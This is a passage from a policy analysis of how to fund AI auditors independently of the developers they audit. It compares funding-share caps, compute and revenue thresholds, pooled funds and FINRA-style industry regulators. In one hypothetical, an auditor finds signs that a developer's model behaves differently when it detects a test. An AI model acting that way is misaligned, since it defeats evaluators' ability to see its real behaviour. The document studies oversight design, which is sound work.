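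The AI laws avoid some of this through their definitions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model counts only if its developer trained it on broad data and designed it for general use, so a weather forecasting model would be outside the bill however much computing it used. A general chatbot two years behind the leaders would count if it had used enough computing, and cheaper hardware will make such models more common. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $140m today would cost $35m in four years. The 10^26 threshold could then miss efficient leading developers while covering companies that copy old methods at a lower price.

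For auditors, a strict cap on funding share can do more damage, because every new specialist firm gets all its revenue from its first client. Suppose a new firm wins one client every six months, and each pays the same. It would exceed a 15% cap until its seventh client arrived, three years after the first. A large accounting firm that opened an AI practice would be under the cap from the first day. Without a grace period, a researcher who left a developer to start an audit firm would probably have to join a large firm instead, and the market would lose a competitor.

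A cap may even discourage established auditors from looking further into a problem. Suppose an evaluator earns $2.8m of its $20m from developer A, a share of 14%, and finds signs that A's model behaves differently when it detects a test. Investigating properly would cost another $300,000. If A pays, its share rises to just over 15%, which breaches a 15% cap. The evaluator could do the extra work for free or hand it to a team that doesn't know the model, but the cheapest choice would be to mention the signs in the report without investigating them.

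## What would make thresholds hold, and what could replace them?

Better drafting could close most of the loopholes described above, though each fix makes a threshold more complicated or less predictable. Auditors would still hope for more work from the companies they audit. Several proposals therefore make developers pay for audits without letting them control the money.

### Repairing the thresholds

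Counting affiliates together stops a payer from staying under a threshold by splitting its payments between related companies. Most of the AI laws count only companies under common control, so a cloud provider that owns 30% of a laboratory may not count as its affiliate. A drafter could lower the test to 20% ownership and apply it to the auditor as well as the payer. An audit firm whose owners also run a consultancy for the same developer would then have to add the consultancy's income from that developer to its own. The change would add paperwork and produce some odd results. For example, two rival developers would count as a single payer if the same investor owned 20% of each, so the rule would need an exception for passive investors.

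Averaging over several years makes it less useful to move income from December to January. It also stops an auditor from escaping a 15% cap by dipping below it every third year. But averages react slowly. If an evaluator's dependence on a developer jumps from 5% to 30% in the third year and its total income stays the same, its three-year average is only about 13%. The delay is worse for fast-growing developers. Yearly revenues of $100m, $300m and $900m average $433m, which is below the Illinois threshold. A law could avoid this by testing developers on their latest 12 months or their three-year average, whichever is higher.

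Illinois requires an audit only if a developer exceeds both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a developer can avoid the audit by staying under whichever is easier. If exceeding either one triggered an audit, the developer would have to stay under both. Brundage and colleagues suggest a version based on capability, with one trigger for general ability and others for particular dangers, so that a model with poor general scores but a dangerous skill in biology would still count. More triggers also mean more false alarms. If each of three triggers wrongly caught 5% of harmless developers, and their errors were unrelated, together they would catch about 14%. Brundage and colleagues propose that regulators with enough technical knowledge grant quick exemptions, but developers could then lobby for them.

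Graduated consequences reduce the reward for staying just below any one threshold. If passing 15% led to an outside review instead, an evaluator at 14% could charge for investigating a worrying result without losing the client. But a regulator has to enforce several thresholds instead of one.

Setting the exit threshold below the entry threshold stops organisations from repeatedly moving in and out of a duty. A developer might become subject to audits at $500m in revenue and be exempt again only after two years below $400m. This is slightly unfair, because a shrinking company with $450m in revenue would pay for an audit while a growing rival of the same size would not.

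Indexation keeps a threshold from becoming outdated. Monetary thresholds are easy to index because the law can tie them to a price index. A compute threshold needs to fall as algorithms improve, and nobody publishes an agreed measure of how fast they improve. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) put the gain in efficiency at around 400% a year, or roughly fivefold. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 4 × 10^24 in two years, whereas a threefold yearly gain would lower it only to about 10^25. A regulator would have to choose between such estimates, and developers would argue for the one that suited them.

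Ball would avoid part of this problem by regulating companies instead of models. Once a company qualified, the rules would cover all its models, including those it used only internally. A large developer could no longer keep nine capable models outside its safety framework by training each with slightly less than 10^26 operations. The drawback is some wasted scrutiny of harmless models.

Public disclosure helps expose payments that accounts conceal. Each audit report could state what share of the auditor's income over three years came from the developer, its affiliates and its large investors, including money that came through another charity or a lead contractor. A rival auditor or former employee who knew of an undeclared payment could then show that the figure was false. But a competitor could often work out the price of the contract from the percentage, and some donors would rather stay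 anonymous.

Finally, a general anti-avoidance standard lets a regulator ignore any arrangement whose main purpose is to stay under a threshold, including schemes the drafters didn't foresee. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes something similar for developers, with case-by-case designation of companies "plainly structured to evade the rules". This could reach a startup that exists only to finish a larger company's training run. It also gives officials a power they could use against a developer they disliked for other reasons, a real concern after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The regulator should at least have to publish its reasons, and the developer should be able to appeal to a court.

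With all these repairs, a cap would measure dependence on one payer fairly well. It would still miss the problem in the Gujarat trial, where auditors probably misreported to win business from other plants as well as to keep the clients they had.

### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues have published the most detailed plan for separating developers' money from their auditors. It starts with a law that makes developers pay a fee in advance. The fee would depend on how much work the assessments were likely to need, based on factors such as how many model families a company had and how much it changed them. The law would also settle what happens to unused money, unpaid fees and a bankrupt company's debts.

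A fund administrator would collect the fees. It would be part of the body that decides who qualifies as an IVO but have its own governance, and outside accountants would audit it every year. The administrator would not see the IVOs' findings, so it could not easily favour those that reached convenient conclusions.

Next, a committee whose members served fixed terms would assign the work. IVOs would bid by submitting an evaluation plan. The committee would reject any plan that fell short on technical quality, security or expertise, and compare prices only among the rest. If several IVOs were good enough, it would rotate the work or choose between them competitively. A developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it would need evidence and could not pick the replacement.

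The administrator would pay the IVO in instalments as it finished collecting data, delivered its evidence and submitted its report. Kalkar and colleagues would ban extra pay for favourable results and also for finding more failures, since an auditor paid more for finding failures might exaggerate them. Good work would instead improve an IVO's chances of further assignments, because the committee would see the results of regular quality reviews.

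Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and retesting models after a fix. The reserve would become available when there was evidence of a risk. Neither the developers nor the original IVO could veto its use, because they are the most likely to be embarrassed by a second look. The reserve could also pay for random re-checks like those in Gujarat, if its release rules allowed them. Another account would give grants for training, shared methods and new IVOs, which would help the new firms that a strict cap tends to keep out.

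The plan shifts the IVOs' dependence from developers to the fund. An IVO that worked only for the fund would get 100% of its income from one payer, and an administrator that turned against it could close it down. This is less dangerous than depending on a developer, because the administrator gains nothing when a model passes. But the administrator's power over IVOs makes published rules and a right of appeal at least as important as the source of the money. Many of the bodies in the plan also don't exist yet.

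Koivula and Tlaie proposed a simpler AI Assessment Fund in 2025. They suggested that each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimated this contribution at $10m to $50m. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period with the same company. It would also give assessors a protected way to report interference.

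Their fund could start sooner because it needs no new law. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. But with no law requiring membership, a company could leave after a bad report. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions, because a developer that rents its computers has little of it and would pay much less than a rival that builds data centres, even if both trained equally dangerous models.

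In an appendix on payment models, Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers in high-stakes industries, and regulators or industry bodies that administer a levy. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but recommend no model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate estimates of the losses they cover, but less reason to study a catastrophe that would cost far more than the policy limit, since they would lose the same amount whether the damage came to $1bn or $100bn. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance would work as an incentive only if the law made developers clearly liable for the harm they caused.

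### What existing levies and trusts show

A private non-profit regulator can be funded by a compulsory levy, as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is. The SEC supervises the PCAOB, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and a later amendment require listed companies and broker-dealers to pay the PCAOB a fee, and according to Kalkar and colleagues it can take legal action against those that don't.

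The levy pays for checking auditors, but listed companies still choose their own auditors and pay them for the audits. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting money from developers, but it is little evidence of whether a central body can assign auditors well.

Drug approval comes closer. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's drug reviews, and a company can't take its application to a more lenient agency. But the fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets for review times with the industry. So companies can gain some influence over an overseer's priorities even when the law requires them to pay. A permanent levy for AI audits would give developers fewer chances to gain that influence.

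In Britain, a financial regulator can choose a firm's reviewer and have the firm pay, without a fund. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a bank or other financial firm by an independent "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. If an AI regulator appointed the reviewer, the developer could not shop around for one, and the government would not have to build a new institution first.

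Skilled-person reviews are also useful because they can respond to a particular concern. An AI regulator that heard about a dangerous model at a startup with 40 employees could order a review regardless of the company's revenue. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a law would have to define what justifies such an order. The law would also need to provide another source of money for companies that could not afford a review.

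Meta's Oversight Board shows how much independence a company can give an oversight body without a law, and the limits of that approach. The board hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta paid for it through an irrevocable trust, with $130m over the first six years, or about $22m a year. The trust holds the contracts with board members, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone can end a member's contract.

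These protections seem to have given the board real freedom to decide individual cases. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both board members, count more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own figure, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. Yoshino and Lemos urge AI developers to set up similar bodies with irrevocable funding.

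Meta cannot take back money it has irrevocably given its Oversight Board, but it can decline to give more. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board relies wholly on Meta for periodic top-ups. Pressure to please Meta should therefore grow as the money runs down, leaving the board less independent with one year's funding left than it was with six. A developer that copied this model could add a year's funding every year, so that its overseers always had several years' money in reserve. If the developer stopped paying, they would have time to finish their work and tell the public what had happened.

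Funding from a second source would also help. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees, independent of the sponsors, oversee its research and review the results.

### The plans for a FINRA for AI

A larger change would be to give the money to an industry body that writes the rules and examines developers itself. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Firms must join and fund it, and they are legally bound by its rules. The SEC supervises FINRA and can veto or change its rules.

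Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a version with independent technical experts on its board, funding from AI companies, and supervision by the federal government. He wanted it running by the end of the year. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. It was still unclear how that regulator would be funded.

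The plan then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, raised concerns about a national AI regulator in an August call with President Trump. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early September the White House was choosing between a FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body, but the order went no further.

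At the end of September the administration instead signed its voluntary accord, under which developers hire their own auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It seems to have neither adopted nor formally dropped the FINRA plan.

The main objection to such a body is that the industry would capture it. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulation can be one part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies. According to the Chinese summary in Huxiu's *美国拟建新AI监管机构，五大难题待解，对中国有何启示？* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues worry more specifically that industry funding would recreate the conflict of interest that exists when companies run their own evaluations. They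 propose that different bodies set standards, build the testing infrastructure and carry out the evaluations, and that allied governments and public-interest groups have a role from the start.

Thomas replies that the design of the body can limit capture. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. Developers would elect the industry members jointly, so no company would own a seat. The government supervisor would decide which companies had to join, and could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers.

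Thomas also argues that a government agency would be less independent than it looks. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president can dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies at will. The president could not dismiss the members of a private board. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, shares this concern about presidential control but prefers an independent board that sets standards and separate auditors who check compliance.

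Gadinis's example is international accounting. The profession set up its own standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time employees of a foundation, gave up their ties to accounting firms, and stopped depending on the industry that had funded them. So a government can push an industry body towards independence if the industry needs something from the government, such as recognition of its standards. AI developers may want a federal standard badly enough for this to work, particularly if it would override state laws.

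Thomas's safeguards are good on the whole, but one seems to work against the others. A new independent member would need the support of separate majorities of the industry members and the independent members, so developers could block anyone they expected to be strict. The levy also dilutes developers' influence less than it appears to, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon both train models and sell computing power. Thomas is probably right that each developer wants its rivals examined closely, but they all benefit if the tests are easy.

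### Should private regulators compete?

Ball proposes several private regulators instead of one. A government commission would license them, and each would publish its own safety standards and audit its members every year. Developers would join voluntarily and in return would be protected from lawsuits by people harmed when someone else misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

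Competition should keep costs down and would let regulators try different methods. One might specialise in open models and another in using AI agents to monitor developers continuously. Nobody knows yet which methods work best, so trying several is a serious advantage over having a single body that could impose the wrong one on everybody.

The risk is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator, as banks once did with rating agencies. To deter this, Ball proposes that if the commission found a regulator negligent, it could revoke the regulator's licence, and every developer that the regulator had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator that certifies careless ones.

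The threat to revoke a regulator's licence might be too drastic to use. If one regulator had certified four of the six largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. The commission would face great pressure to give the regulator another chance. Developers would know this, so they might feel safest with the regulator that had the most members. A commission that could also impose fines or stop a regulator from taking new members would be more credible.

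Kalkar and colleagues' fund would keep some competition among IVOs without letting developers choose between them. The IVOs would still compete on methods, quality and price, but they would be trying to impress a committee that doesn't sell AI models.

### Thresholds and pooled funds compared

A cap on funding share and a compulsory pooled fund have quite different strengths.

| | Cap on funding share | Compulsory pooled fund |
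|---|---|---|
| Capture | Developer still chooses its auditor | Developers may lobby the administrator or whoever sets the fees |
| Cost | Low for government; auditors must find other clients | New institution, staff and levy |
| Speed | Can start once auditors have time to adjust | Probably takes years to set up |
| Expertise | May exclude specialists with few clients | Can pay specialists and train new ones |
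| Developer refuses to pay | No audit, unless a separate law requires one | Legal action, with the reserve covering urgent work |

The difference in speed matters because developers are hiring auditors now. A legislature could require disclosure and set a temporary cap while it built a fund. It could also let a regulator appoint auditors at the developer's expense, as in Britain, which would stop developers from choosing their own auditors years before a fund was ready.

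Refusals to pay would do the most damage to a voluntary fund. Suppose six developers contribute $20m each, and two leave after critical reports. The fund must either cut its work from $120m to $80m or ask each remaining member for $30m, which gives them a reason to leave too. A compulsory fund that collects a year's fees in advance can keep working while it sues developers that refuse to pay. Thomas suggests that the government buy only from developers that follow the new body's standards, which could put some pressure on them before Congress passes a law.

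A developer might also pay its fee and then refuse to let the auditor see anything useful. Kalkar and colleagues would allow an IVO to report insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a developer could not get a clean report by withholding information. According to Huxiu, Nguyen and colleagues would tie companies' funding commitments to access to their models. Both ideas would help, but an auditor will sometimes need a legal order to get access.

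### Does a pooled fund still need thresholds?

A fund still needs a threshold for who contributes, but it can do much less harm than one that triggers a full audit. Suppose developers pay 0.05% of their annual AI spending above $100m. A company that spends $101m owes $500, so it has almost no reason to stay under the threshold. One that spends $20bn owes about $10m. Six such companies would contribute about $60m a year, which is less than the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, so the rate would probably have to be higher.

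The PCAOB's levy already has such a threshold, and listed companies with a market value below $75m generally don't pay it. Thomas would instead require any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations to join the FINRA-style body. Startups would then have a say in the rules, and Thomas thinks the cost of taking part would be trivial compared with their spending on computing.

A fund can also separate the companies that pay for audits from the companies being audited. Larger developers could pay to audit a small developer's dangerous model, so the threshold for an audit could depend on risk alone. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers consider how severe and reversible the possible harm is, how much a system does without human control, and what people use it for. They would want an audit when a model screens job applicants, for example, but perhaps not when the same model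 drafts emails.

Auditors' income from outside the fund would still need limits. Suppose an IVO earns $9m from the fund and takes a $1.5m research grant from a developer it may have to assess. The developer then provides about 14% of the IVO's funding, which falls under a 15% cap only because the fund's money dilutes the developer's share. Kalkar and colleagues already propose barring IVOs from selling advice to companies they evaluate. A legislature could extend that ban to grants and free computing credits, since an IVO with steady work from the fund would no longer need them.
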